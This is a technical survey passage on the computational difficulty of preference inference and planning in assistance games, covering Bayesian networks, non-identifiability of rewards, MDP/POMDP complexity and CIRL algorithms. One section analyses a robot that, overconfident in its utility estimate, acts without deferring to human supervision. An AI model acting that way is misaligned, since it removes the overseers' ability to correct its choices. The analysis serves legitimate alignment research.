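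These worst-case results are about arbitrary networks, and they don't apply to networks with certain kinds of structure. If there is at most one path between any two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, an algorithm by the computer scientist Judea Pearl updates all the probabilities quickly. Two traits that both influence the same two dinners break this condition, because they form a loop. Suermondt and Cooper, in *Updating Probabilities in Multiply-Connected Belief Networks*, describe Pearl's remedy, which is to fix the values of enough variables to break every loop, run the fast algorithm for each combination of those values and combine the results. Fixing one yes-or-no trait takes two runs and fixing five takes 32. If breaking the loops requires fixing thirty, the method again has to work through about a billion combinations.

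Probabilities close to zero also make inference difficult. A machine can approximate an answer by simulating many people and keeping those who behave like the real one. But if a particular month of choices has a probability of one in a billion, the machine has to simulate about a billion people to find a match. *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* (Dagum and Chavez, 1993) identifies such near-zero probabilities as a problem for simulation methods.

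The difficulty of approximation also depends on how extreme the probabilities in the network are. *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) presents an efficient method for networks whose probabilities all stay above some fixed minimum. In the dinner example, the less likely answer has a probability of 12 percent when α is 1, but only about two in a billion when α is 10. A person who chooses erratically is therefore easier to reason about in this respect, although each of their choices reveals less.

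The method doesn't help with every question. Abdelbar, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi prove in *Complexity of approximating MAPs for belief networks with bounded probabilities* that finding or even approximating the most probable explanation stays NP-hard when all the probabilities are moderate. An assistant may therefore be able to estimate the probability that a person needs rest, which is enough for many decisions, without being able to find the most probable complete description of that person.

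### The chess player who wanted to lose

All these methods can infer the wrong ranking if their model of how people choose is wrong. As Russell warns, a machine that assumes people play chess perfectly might conclude that the loser of a game wanted to lose, since a perfect player trying to win would not have made the losing move.

The Boltzmann model reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a machine initially assigns a probability of one in a thousand to a player wanting to lose. The player reaches a position with two moves, one that wins with best play and one that loses. A player who wants to win values a win at 1 and a loss at −1, and a player who wants to lose values them the other way around. If α is 2, a player who wants to win makes the losing move 1.8 percent of the time. One such blunder raises the probability that the player wants to lose to 5 percent, a second raises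 it to 75 percent, and a third to over 99 percent. The model treats mistakes as independent, so it can't explain why a weak player keeps making the same kind.

Suppose the loss is five moves away, and the machine instead assumes that the player looks only two moves ahead. Under that assumption, both moves look equally good to the player whatever they want, so the blunder is no evidence of their goal and the probability stays at one in a thousand. If the player later takes a win that is one move away, the machine has good evidence that they wanted to win.

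Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman built such limits into models of choice in 2015. In one example, someone sets off for a vegetarian café but gives in to temptation at a doughnut shop on the way, although another branch was closer to where they started. A perfectly rational doughnut lover would have gone to the nearer branch. The behaviour makes sense for someone who prefers the café from a distance but overvalues whatever is immediately available. Their program infers the bias and the preferences together. People shown similar behaviour also explained it by systematic departures from good planning.

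Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues applied a similar idea to longer tasks in 2020. They modelled a person who searches for a plan for a limited time, carries out part of it and then plans again. The model can represent someone who uses a key on the wrong door and only later realizes they needed it elsewhere. Their program inferred goals accurately from successful and failed attempts, and did better than standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. They gave it the possible goals in advance, so it did not have to find a ranking of all futures.

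The limits on human thinking that make a complete ranking look implausible can also reduce the computation a machine needs to explain behaviour. To predict someone who plans an entire month perfectly, the machine has to find the best plan for the whole month. If the person looks only two decisions ahead, the machine needs to check at most four combinations for each decision, or 120 in total. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take advantage of this by extending the plans they attribute to a person only as that person takes new actions.

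The machine still has to know which limits apply. Russell points out that people organise their behaviour in hierarchies. Someone writing an essay decides to write the introduction first, then chooses words and presses keys. A person who declines four dinners in a row may be working towards a deadline they set weeks ago. A machine that doesn't know about the deadline could easily infer that they dislike company.

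The machine will often be wrong about such things, so how it represents its uncertainty matters. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study a robot that can act, do nothing or leave the decision to a human. They prove that when the human's rationality is limited, the robot stays under human supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about the human's utility.

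For example, suppose a robot estimates that an action is worth 1 to a person who judges such actions correctly 90 percent of the time. If the robot treats the estimate as exact, deferring is worth only 0.9, so it acts without asking. But if the estimate is the average of an 80 percent chance of 3 and a 20 percent chance of −7, deferring is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 7, or about 2, so the robot defers.

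Benavoli and colleagues also show that a person who has to choose between options they cannot compare will look irrational to the robot, because they may choose differently next time. A robot using a Boltzmann model would take these reversals as a sign that the options are almost equally good. It would then conclude that ten dollars could sway the person torn between nursing and the violin.

### Explanations that fit the same behaviour

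Faster computers would speed up inference, but they don't help when several reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well. On Bajgar and colleagues' smallest grid, a simulated expert always headed for a corner that had a reward of 10 and ended the episode. But this behaviour was also compatible with a slightly negative reward there if the other squares were bad too, since the expert might have been escaping from them. Similarly, someone may go to a party because they like parties or because they can't stand being at home.

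More varied observations can settle cases like this. If the person could also spend the evening at a quiet café, their choice would help separate the two explanations. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a deeper ambiguity that remains even if the machine knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

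They divide a person into a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including all of the person's biases. The machine sees only the behaviour and has to infer both. Suppose someone accepts every dinner invitation and is exhausted at work the next day. At least four explanations fit perfectly:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
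|---|---|
| Company, and to be rested at work | Reasonably well, but underestimates tiredness |
| Nothing at all | Follows a fixed set of habits |
| To do exactly what they do at each moment | Always picks the most rewarding action |
| To avoid exactly what they do at each moment | Always picks the least rewarding action |

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Observing behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward function without assumptions about the planner. If every decision in the month is worth 1 when the assistant gets it right and −1 when it gets it wrong, the worst month is 60 points below the best. An assistant that can't rule out any reward function can't guarantee to lose less than 30 points, the average loss from tossing a coin for each decision.

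Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this problem, because the last three explanations in the table are about as simple as an explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any such program also determines the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The last three explanations add only a line or two to that description.

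The first explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify how far each choice falls short of what the person wanted, and human biases are intricate. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers influenced what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine, and a full account of the planner would have to include such differences. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that this explanation needs a longer program, and they label the claim a conjecture. For programming languages in which basic operations are short, they prove the claim about the other three explanations.

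A preference for simplicity has another problem that does not rely on the conjecture. If we reverse both parts of the most sensible explanation of someone's behaviour, the person wants the opposite and plans to get the opposite of what they want. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same, and the program is only slightly longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a person who pursues good months imperfectly from one who pursues terrible months and fails in a way that produces the same behaviour. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

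People rarely worry about this when they judge each other. They assume, for example, that others usually do better than chance at getting what they want, which rules out the reversed explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions and think progress will come from using them. They observe that people often agree about what someone else wants and where that person is being irrational. Since behaviour alone can't produce this agreement, people must share some of the assumptions.

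A machine that could look inside a person's head would still have to make assumptions to infer what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want to win his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confident manner, that his cards are better. These opposite wishes lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, her code might show whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But anyone reading the code would have to assume that its variables mean what their names suggest, and the human brain has no such labels.

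An assistance game supplies the missing assumptions through its prior over θ and its model of how the human acts. Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that a machine can't learn what people want from behaviour without such assumptions, so it doesn't rule out learning in an assistance game. The assumptions are hard to choose well. People disagree about which answers are rational in some well-known decision problems, and in one study some participants changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Ordinary assumptions about people greatly narrow the range of explanations for their behaviour, but a cautious machine may still have to assign probability to several explanations.

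### Choices that an easy utility function can explain

Revealed preference, the economists' method of inferring preferences from choices, can reduce the computation that inference requires in some settings. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Bayesian Stopping Time* (2020) considers someone who gathers information until they decide to stop and act, such as a traveller who compares hotels before booking. Earlier methods solved the traveller's problem again for each candidate search cost. The revealed-preference method only checks whether a set of convex inequalities has a solution, which computers can do efficiently.

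In 2011, Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman used revealed preference to study what computational limits imply about consumers. They proved that if a finite record of purchases fits any utility function, it also fits one that a computer can maximise in polynomial time. So no such record can show that shoppers face too hard a problem to be maximising a utility function, even though choosing the best purchases within a budget is NP-hard in general.

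Suppose an assistant has watched someone plan twelve months, each with different prices and a different budget, and the choices never contradict each other. The assistant ranks the twelve plans so that each month's plan is above any of the others the person could have afforded that month. If a new plan includes everything chosen in one or more of the twelve, it gets the same score as the best of those. To find a best plan for a thirteenth month, the assistant only has to check which of the twelve the person can now afford and pick the highest-ranked.

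This removes one argument against Russell's definition. Even if maximising utility is intractable in general, people's choices may fit a utility function that is easy to maximise. But the theorem applies only to choices that fit some utility function, which excludes the preference reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found. It also concerns shopping from a list of prices, which is much simpler than choosing among lotteries over complete futures.

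The theorem also doesn't show that the easy function is the person's own. The function built from twelve plans explains every choice so far, but it assigns no value to seeing an old friend unless the visit completes one of those plans. Another function could fit the same twelve months and lead to a completely different plan for the thirteenth. Deciding which function describes the person requires assumptions about how preferences carry over to new situations. A machine that picks the first function because it is quick to maximise may plan efficiently for preferences the person doesn't have.

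## How hard it is to plan with a known or partly known ranking

An assistant that had the exact reward for every step of the thirty-decision month would still have to find the best of more than a billion futures, or one close to the best. It could often do this without examining most of them. The amount of computation needed depends less on the number of futures than on what the assistant can observe and whether someone else is acting on different information.

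### Planning backwards from the last day

Suppose the person gets a dinner invitation every evening and starts each day either rested or tired. Going out is worth 3 to a rested person and 1 to a tired one, and staying in is worth 0. After an evening at home, the person always starts the next day rested. After an evening out, a rested person has a 50 percent chance of starting the next day tired, and a tired person always does.

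The assistant begins with the 30th, when there is no next day to consider. Going out is best in either condition, so the evening is worth 3 to a rested person and 1 to a tired one. On the 29th, a rested person who goes out gets 3 at once and an average of 2 on the 30th. The total of 5 beats the 0 + 3 from staying in. A tired person gets 1 + 1 from going out but 0 + 3 from staying in, and should stay in. The assistant can then use the totals 5 and 3 to plan the 28th, and so on back to the 1st:

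| Day | Best total if rested | Best choice if rested | Best total if tired | Best choice if tired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | Go out | 1 | Go out |
| 29 | 5 | Go out | 3 | Stay in |
| 28 | 7 | Go out | 5 | Stay in |
| 1 | 61 | Go out | 59 | Stay in |

This method is dynamic programming, which the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s. Its general rule is

Vₜ(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′) ],

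where Vₜ(s) is the best expected total from day t onwards in state s, and the sum runs over the possible states s′ on the next day. The month takes 120 such calculations, one for each answer in each condition on each day. Comparing all the policies would take far longer. A policy has to give an answer for 60 combinations of day and condition, so there are 2⁶⁰ policies, or about 10¹⁸.

The shortcut works because the rewards add up. Many histories can leave the person tired on the 29th, but the rewards already collected are fixed by then and don't affect which continuation is best, so one number covers all of those histories. If the person wanted exactly fifteen dinners out, planning would again require a running count, and the table would need up to 31 entries for each one it has now.

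### From a table of states to a list of facts

When the machine always sees the current state, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (1995) explain in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* that a computer can translate any MDP without a fixed last day into a linear program and solve it in time polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the length of the numbers involved. If there is a fixed last day, as in the month example, dynamic programming solves the MDP directly.

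A polynomial-time algorithm can still take a long time. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, one round of dynamic programming takes on the order of |A| × |S|² steps, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With two actions and a million states, that is 2 × 10¹² steps, though far fewer if each state leads to only a few others. If the problem has no last day, the machine has to repeat the round until the values settle, which takes longer the more the future counts. *Variance Reduced Value Iteration and Faster Algorithms for Solving Markov Decision Processes* (2017) gives a time bound for finding an approximate solution that grows slightly faster than 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.999 therefore multiplies the bound by more than a hundred.

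A poor algorithm can also make an easy problem slow to solve. Littman and colleagues describe a family of MDPs with N states in which a natural method, correcting the policy at one state at a time, goes through 2^(N/2 − 2) policies before it finds the best one, even though the best policy differs from the starting policy in only one state. With 64 states, that is about a billion policies. Correcting every state in each round avoids this and takes polynomial time for any fixed discount factor.

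All these results express the amount of computation needed in terms of the number of states. People usually describe a situation by listing facts, such as whether the person is tired, has booked a flight or has lent out the car. Thirty yes-or-no facts produce about a billion states, even though the description of the problem may fit on a few pages.

*The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* reports that, for such descriptions, deciding whether a good enough plan exists is EXP-complete in general. EXP-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve in exponential time, and it is proven that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve them. Planning is this hard because a few rules about a few hundred facts can describe a process that passes through an enormous number of situations before it ends, and predicting where the process leads can take about as long as running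 it.

If plans can only have a polynomial number of steps, as in the thirty-decision month, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. A computer can follow one possible course of events to its end, go back to the last fork and try the next branch. This takes little memory because the computer stores only the current branch, but it may have to visit every branch.

### When part of the situation is hidden

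In an MDP, the assistant can forget how the person became tired, but in a POMDP it can't see part of the state, so any past observation may be a clue to the hidden part. Its policy has to say what to do after each possible history of observations. If it observes one yes-or-no answer a day, there are 2²⁹ possible histories by the morning of day 30.

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that planning over a finite horizon with a partly hidden state is PSPACE-complete, even when the description lists every state. The machine can replace each history with a belief about the current state, but this doesn't necessarily reduce the number of cases, because the belief summarises the space of histories "without shrinking" it (*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, 2026).

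Sometimes the number of cases does shrink, because many histories lead to the same belief. For example, the assistant that is unsure whether a person wants company or rest expects them to accept 80 percent of invitations if they want company and 20 percent if they want rest. Each refusal cancels out one acceptance, so the assistant's belief depends only on the number of acceptances minus the number of refusals. Over the month, it faces about a billion histories but only 465 combinations of day and belief. If each invitation gave a different amount of information, nearly every history could lead to a different belief. The proof of PSPACE-completeness allows for such cases but does not show that they are common.

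Requiring the policy to have a short description also makes the problem easier in theory. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best such policy falls into a class between NP and PSPACE. A computer could guess a short policy and write it down, but would still have to add up the policy's results over a huge number of possible futures. No tractable method is known for this either.

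### Two players with separate information

Planning is even harder when two players share a goal but observe different things. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that this problem is NEXP-complete, even with two players and a horizon shorter than the number of states. They expect any algorithm for it to take doubly exponential time in the worst case, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially.

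The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to decide whether a few types of square tile can cover a floor of 32,768 by 32,768 squares, given rules about which types may lie next to each other. In the game, 60 coin tosses pick two squares of the floor. Each player sees the position of only one of them and names a type of tile for it. The players lose a point if their answers break a rule, for example if the squares are neighbours and the tiles don't match, or if they are the same square and the tiles differ.

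Neither player knows which square the other has seen. They can be certain of never losing a point only if they have agreed in advance on a tile for every square and those tiles validly cover the whole floor. The game lasts 61 steps and has a short description, but planning it perfectly means solving a puzzle with about a billion squares. If the players could tell each other what they saw, they would only have to find two tiles that suit those two squares.

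*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief. A channel that makes all observations public restores that belief and turns the problem back into a POMDP. But just giving the players some way to communicate may not help. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2004) found that communication did not change the worst-case complexity of any class of problems they considered. They also identified some classes, with independent players and a clear goal, that can be solved in polynomial time.

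### How assistance games avoid the hardest case

An assistance game belongs to the family of problems that Bernstein and colleagues studied, but its only private information is θ, which never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this fact by imagining a coordinator who sees everything that both players can see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ. The human then takes the action that the rule assigns to their own θ.

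The coordinator is a single decision-maker facing a POMDP whose number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ. In a general team problem, the hidden state would also have to include each player's private observations, which grow in number with every step.

No such coordinator exists in practice. The solution describes what the human and robot could achieve if they agreed on a complete pair of policies before the human learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a real system would also have to handle coordination failures.

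The reduction also adds computation. If there are 10 possible values of θ and 10 human actions, the coordinator can choose among 10¹⁰ rules for the human. If the robot also has 10 actions, the coordinator has 10¹¹ options at every step.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed most of these options in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method also plans backwards, so by the time it considers the human's move, it has already fixed how the robot will respond to each possible human action. It can therefore work out the best action separately for each θ. In symbols, the human's value for action aᴴ is

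Q(s, aᴴ) = Σ T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) × α(s′),

where T is the probability of moving to state s′ and α(s′) is the value of the robot's planned response from there. The method picks the aᴴ with the highest Q. What the human would do with one θ doesn't change the value of their action with another, as long as the robot's plan stays fixed. For each plan and each state of the world, the method checks 10 × 10 = 100 combinations of preference and action rather than 10¹⁰ rules, and it still finds an optimal solution.

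Malik and colleagues tested this on a game in which a human and a robot cook together and only the human knows the recipe. With two ingredients, the times in seconds were:

| Possible recipes | Standard method | Modified method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 394.5 | 0.11 |
| 4 | Out of memory | 0.16 |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.31 |

With three ingredients, the standard method did not finish within two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. In the solutions, the human signalled to the robot which meal they wanted. In one game, a human who wanted soup began with tomatoes, which a sandwich didn't need. A human who wanted a sandwich did nothing at first, because bread or meat could have been for either dish. The robot inferred from the pause that the human wanted a sandwich, and made one.

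This depends on the human using the signals. When the simulated human acted as if cooking alone, the pair made the right dish only about 70 percent of the time, and about 40 percent if the human also made mistakes. The modified method can plan for an imperfect human by averaging over their likely actions instead of assuming they take the best one, but it needs a model of how likely each action is.

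Malik and colleagues' method reduces the computation in each step of planning, but the problem is still a POMDP. A complete plan must specify what the robot will do after every possible human action. If the robot and the human each have 10 actions, there are 10 plans for one step, 10 × 10¹⁰ = 10¹¹ for two steps and 10¹¹¹ for three. The program can discard plans that are never best, but nothing guarantees that only a few will remain.

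Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a class of games in which the robot needs to plan under uncertainty for only one step. In their example, a human and a robot build one of two shapes out of blocks. The first shape needs its next block at the side, while the second can take it equally well at the side or on top. The robot starts by giving the first shape a probability of 25 percent, and the human places a block at the side. If the robot assumes that the human ignores the robot when choosing a move, it raises the probability to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5), or 40 percent, and builds the second shape. A human who wants the first shape cannot prevent this, since placing the block on top would not have helped either.

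A robot that expects the human to send clear signals reasons instead that someone who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top, because that move fits only the second shape. It therefore infers from the block at the side that the human wants the first shape. Both players then know the goal and face an ordinary MDP. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that their procedure finds an optimal pair of policies whenever actions can separate the goals in this way. A person with only two buttons, however, cannot reveal in one step which of a billion possible rankings is right.

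### A guarantee for repeated one-step games

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), who include Russell, prove how well an efficient algorithm can do in a simpler kind of assistance game. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, the players repeat a game with a single step:

1. The human learns which of N possible preferences applies in this round and takes one of M_H actions.
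2. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and takes one of M_A actions.
3. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, and the next round begins.

The preference can change from round to round, but the players' actions must not affect how it changes. A human policy assigns an action to each preference, and an assistant policy assigns a response to each human action. With N preferences, M_H human actions and M_A assistant responses, there are M_H^N × M_A^(M_H) joint policies, or 10²⁰ if all three numbers are 10.

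Suppose that every evening a person craves one of N dishes and can press one of M_H buttons. The assistant then books one of M_A restaurants, each of which serves some of the dishes. The reward is 1 if the restaurant serves the dish the person craves and 0 otherwise. Once the players agree on which restaurant each button stands for, the person only needs to press a button for a restaurant that serves that dish. The remaining task is to choose the assistant's policy, of which there are 10¹⁰ with ten buttons and ten restaurants.

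The search is manageable because extra options bring diminishing returns. A new restaurant adds less to a list that already covers most dishes than to a short one. Functions with this property are called submodular, and there are good approximate methods for maximising them.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues first let the plan contain fractions, so a button could stand for one restaurant with a weight of 0.3 and another with a weight of 0.7. This turns the search into a continuous problem that computers can solve efficiently. The program then picks one restaurant per button at random, using the weights as probabilities.

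Rounding reduces the reward somewhat. If ten buttons each have a weight of 0.1 on a restaurant that serves ramen, the weights add up to 1, so ramen counts as fully covered in the fractional plan. After rounding, the probability that at least one button leads to ramen is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. With more buttons and smaller weights that still add up to 1, this probability falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2 percent. The algorithm guarantees 1 − 1/e of the best possible total, minus a shortfall called regret.

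With R for the total reward over T rounds and R* for the total that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, the guarantee is

R ≥ (1 − 1/e) × R* − regret.

The regret grows roughly in proportion to T^(3/4), so the average regret per round approaches zero as T grows. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the human announce a change of policy through a series of actions, the regret grows more slowly, roughly in proportion to √T. With ten actions to choose from, a series of ten is enough to identify any of the 10¹⁰ assistant policies.

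The bounds are far from practical for ordinary users. When N, M_H and M_A are all 10, and ignoring constant factors, the regret bound exceeds the guaranteed share for about the first 10¹⁵ rounds without a code and about the first 10¹⁰ with one. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say the dependence on the numbers of actions may be loose.

The guarantee also requires a lot from the human. Before each round, the human must run the central algorithm on all the preferences so far, calculate policies for both players, and follow the human's policy. The assistant's side is simpler because it runs one standard learning program for each human action and needs to observe only the actions and rewards. A real person would presumably need a computer to do this, which raises the question of why they could not use that computer to tell the assistant what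 they want.

### Why no efficient algorithm does better

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that, unless RP = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a share larger than 1 − 1/e with a similar bound on regret. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomised program can solve in polynomial time without ever wrongly answering yes, and with at least a fixed chance of answering yes when that is correct. Most computer scientists doubt that RP includes every problem in NP.

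The proof uses games like the one with the restaurants. Assigning a restaurant to each of k buttons is the same task as choosing k restaurants that together serve as many dishes as possible. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where some k sets (here, menus) cover everything from cases where no k sets cover much more than 63.2 percent. An assistant that could reliably do better than 63.2 percent could tell these cases apart.

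Finding the best meaning for each button is hard even when the restaurants' menus are public and every dish is equally likely, so the difficulty does not come from learning. The example becomes easy if there are at least as many buttons as dishes, because each dish can then have its own button. The limit matters most when people can signal only a small part of what they want, although ordinary language gives them far more signals than the example's ten buttons.

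A separate result shows why the sequence of preferences must be fixed in advance. If an adversary can choose each preference after seeing how the players have acted so far, the players can lose a constant amount per round compared with the best fixed pair of policies, however much computing power they have. With ten preferences and nine human actions, the average loss is at least 0.4. This model is pessimistic, because people don't choose their cravings to defeat an assistant. But their preferences do respond to what happens to them, and the positive result doesn't cover that.

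The algorithm's running time is polynomial in N, the number of possible preferences, but this bound isn't useful if every ranking of complete futures counts as a preference. The thirty-decision month has about 2 to the power of 31 billion rankings. Even if the assistant assumes thirty additive weights with ten possible values each, N is 10³⁰. A one-step game may need far fewer preferences, since only the rewards available in that step matter, but then someone has to convert the value of everything that follows into a reward for that step. One could instead treat the whole month as a single step, but the assistant might then have 2³⁰ actions. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave long interactions with a fixed preference as an open problem.

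### What worst-case results leave open

The guaranteed share of 63.2 percent is unusual. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001) show in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that, for several kinds of POMDP, efficient algorithms are unlikely to guarantee any fixed share of the best result, or a result within any fixed distance of it. They prove some of these limits outright, while others rest on the assumption that classes such as P and NP are different. Accepting a nearly optimal plan therefore does not, in general, remove the difficulty.

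A program may still find excellent plans for most of the problems it is given. An assistant that plans dinners will probably never face anything like a floor with a billion tiles, and its beliefs may reduce to a few hundred cases, as they did with company and rest. But no theorem establishes how often real preferences and households have such structure, so finding out requires testing programs on realistic tasks.

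Worst-case results also depend on which quantity is allowed to grow. *A sparse sampling algorithm for near-optimal planning in large Markov decision processes*, by Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng, presents a method whose running time does not depend on the number of states. The method requires only a simulator that can generate a possible next state for any state and action.

From the current state, the program tries each action several times in the simulator. It does the same from each state it reaches, down to a fixed depth. Then it works backwards, averaging the samples for each action and picking the action with the best average. It can ignore almost all states because the accuracy of an average depends on the sample size and on how much the results vary, and hardly at all on the size of the population. This is also why a poll of a thousand people works about as well for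 a large country as for a small one.

The method can handle states described by 300 facts as easily as states described by 30 if the simulator is fast. It can also help when the person's preferences are hidden, if the assistant has a fixed model of how the person behaves. The assistant can then treat its belief about those preferences as part of the state, and it doesn't matter that there are infinitely many possible beliefs. Updating the belief still takes time, so the list of candidate preferences has to be short or have a structure that makes updating fast.

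The computation this method needs grows exponentially with how far ahead it looks. With two actions and ten samples of each, every additional step multiplies the number of samples by 20. Looking five days ahead takes 3.2 million samples at the deepest level, and thirty days takes about 10³⁹. If each day counts half as much as the day before, everything after the first week adds less than 1 percent to the total, so the program can stop there. But if each day counts 99 percent as much as the day before, it takes more than 450 days for a day's weight to fall below 1 percent of the first day's.

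Sham Kakade's thesis, *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, presents algorithms that need a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the horizon and still doesn't depend on the number of states, but their guarantees are more restricted. The number of samples also grows with the complexity of the class of policies under consideration, so someone has to choose a manageable class first. Needing few samples doesn't ensure a short running time either, since searching even a modest class for its best policy can itself be hard.

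## Approximations used in assistance-game research and what they give up

Programs that play large assistance games solve them only approximately. Researchers simplify the preferences, the time horizon, the model of the human, the search or the plan, often several at once. Every simplification saves computation by ignoring something. For some, a formula gives an upper bound on the resulting error, but for others the error can be arbitrarily large.

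### A small family of rewards

Nearly all assistance games restrict what the human might want. Laidlaw and colleagues note that the few earlier experiments used about ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. With ten goals, the robot's belief is a list of ten probabilities, whereas a belief about every ranking of the thirty-decision month would need a probability for each of 2 to the power of 31 billion rankings.

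The person's real preference might not be on the robot's list. Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so a preference that starts at zero stays at zero. More evidence only makes the robot more confident in the listed preference that fits best, even if it fits poorly.

Suppose a flight and a hotel are worth 4 together, but having only one of them is worth −3. An assistant that uses additive weights has only seen months with both bookings or neither. It correctly learns that the two weights add up to 4, so at least one booking must have a weight of 2 or more. If the other booking is cancelled, the assistant may keep this remaining one and count it as a gain of at least 2, when the person actually loses 3. Seeing more months with both bookings or neither will never correct the mistake.

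### A short horizon

A program can save a great deal of work by planning only the next H steps. Here the error has a simple limit. If no reward is larger than R_max and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the neglected rewards add up to at most

γᴴR_max + γᴴ⁺¹R_max + γᴴ⁺²R_max + … = γᴴ · R_max/(1 − γ).

At a γ of 0.99, the entire future is worth at most 100 times R_max, the largest reward possible in a single step. Planning 459 steps ahead limits the value of the neglected later steps to at most 1 percent of that maximum, or R_max.

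| γ | Most the whole future can be worth | Steps needed to neglect at most 1% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 × R_max | 44 |
| 0.95 | 20 × R_max | 90 |
| 0.99 | 100 × R_max | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 × R_max | 4,603 |

Even 44 steps are too many for a search that branches at every step, so most programs search only a few steps ahead and add an estimate of the value of everything afterwards. If that estimate is wrong by at most ε, a search of H steps leaves an error today of at most γᴴε. With a γ of 0.95, searching five steps ahead only reduces this limit to 77 percent of ε, so the quality of the plan depends mostly on the estimate.

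Lowering γ also shortens the necessary horizon, but it changes the preferences that the program serves. Laidlaw and colleagues use a γ of 0.95 in games that can last 1,500 steps. This discount does little harm when the task is to build a house from blocks, because it mainly favors building sooner. If a step were a day, however, a reward a year away would count for less than a hundred-millionth of the same reward today, so the assistant would accept a huge loss next year for a small gain now.

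### A model in place of the person

Solving an assistance game exactly means choosing the human's and robot's policies together. Most practical methods instead fix a model of the human and look for the robot's best response to it. This makes the human part of the environment and turns the two-player game into a POMDP in which the robot is the only decision-maker.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, used this simplification to train a coach for drone racing. The coach blends the learner's controls with an expert program's and decides how much to help. Its simulated learners follow the Boltzmann model and make fewer mistakes at higher skill levels. Each success or failure may change their skill, with a probability that depends on their current level. A success, for example, is most likely to improve a novice.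 Wang and colleagues varied these probabilities at random during training to avoid fitting the coach to one simulated learner. This is not exactly how people learn to fly, but the coach still helped real people. In a study with 33 participants, lap times fell by an average of 27.9 percent after 40 minutes of training with the coach, compared with 11.3 and 6.2 percent with two other coaching methods.

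Their coaching problem isn't an assistance game, because the players have different objectives. The learner wants fast laps now, with help, while the coach wants the learner to fly well alone later. Players in an assistance game share one reward, so an assistance game could represent this situation only if the learner also aimed to improve their later skill.

A robot that responds perfectly to a model of human behaviour can still respond badly to a real person, and the model's small errors accumulate. If the model mispredicts one action in a hundred and its mistakes are independent, it has a 63 percent chance of at least one mistake in a hundred steps. After a mistake, the robot may be planning for a situation that never arises. A fixed model also can't capture how people change their behaviour once they learn how the robot reacts.

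### Sampled search

If the human and the robot each have 20,000 possible actions, two rounds can unfold in 1.6 × 10¹⁷ ways. Tree search simulates a small number of these continuations and concentrates on actions that have gone well so far, so it can plan further ahead than a method that samples every action equally.

Planning by simulation can overlook an action that looks poor at first but pays off later. It can also overlook rare disasters. If an action leads to a disaster once in a thousand times, a hundred simulations will all miss it about 90 percent of the time. The action's average score then looks fine, even if the disaster is bad enough to outweigh everything else. More simulations reduce this error, but a disaster that is ten times rarer requires about ten times as many.

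### Subgoals

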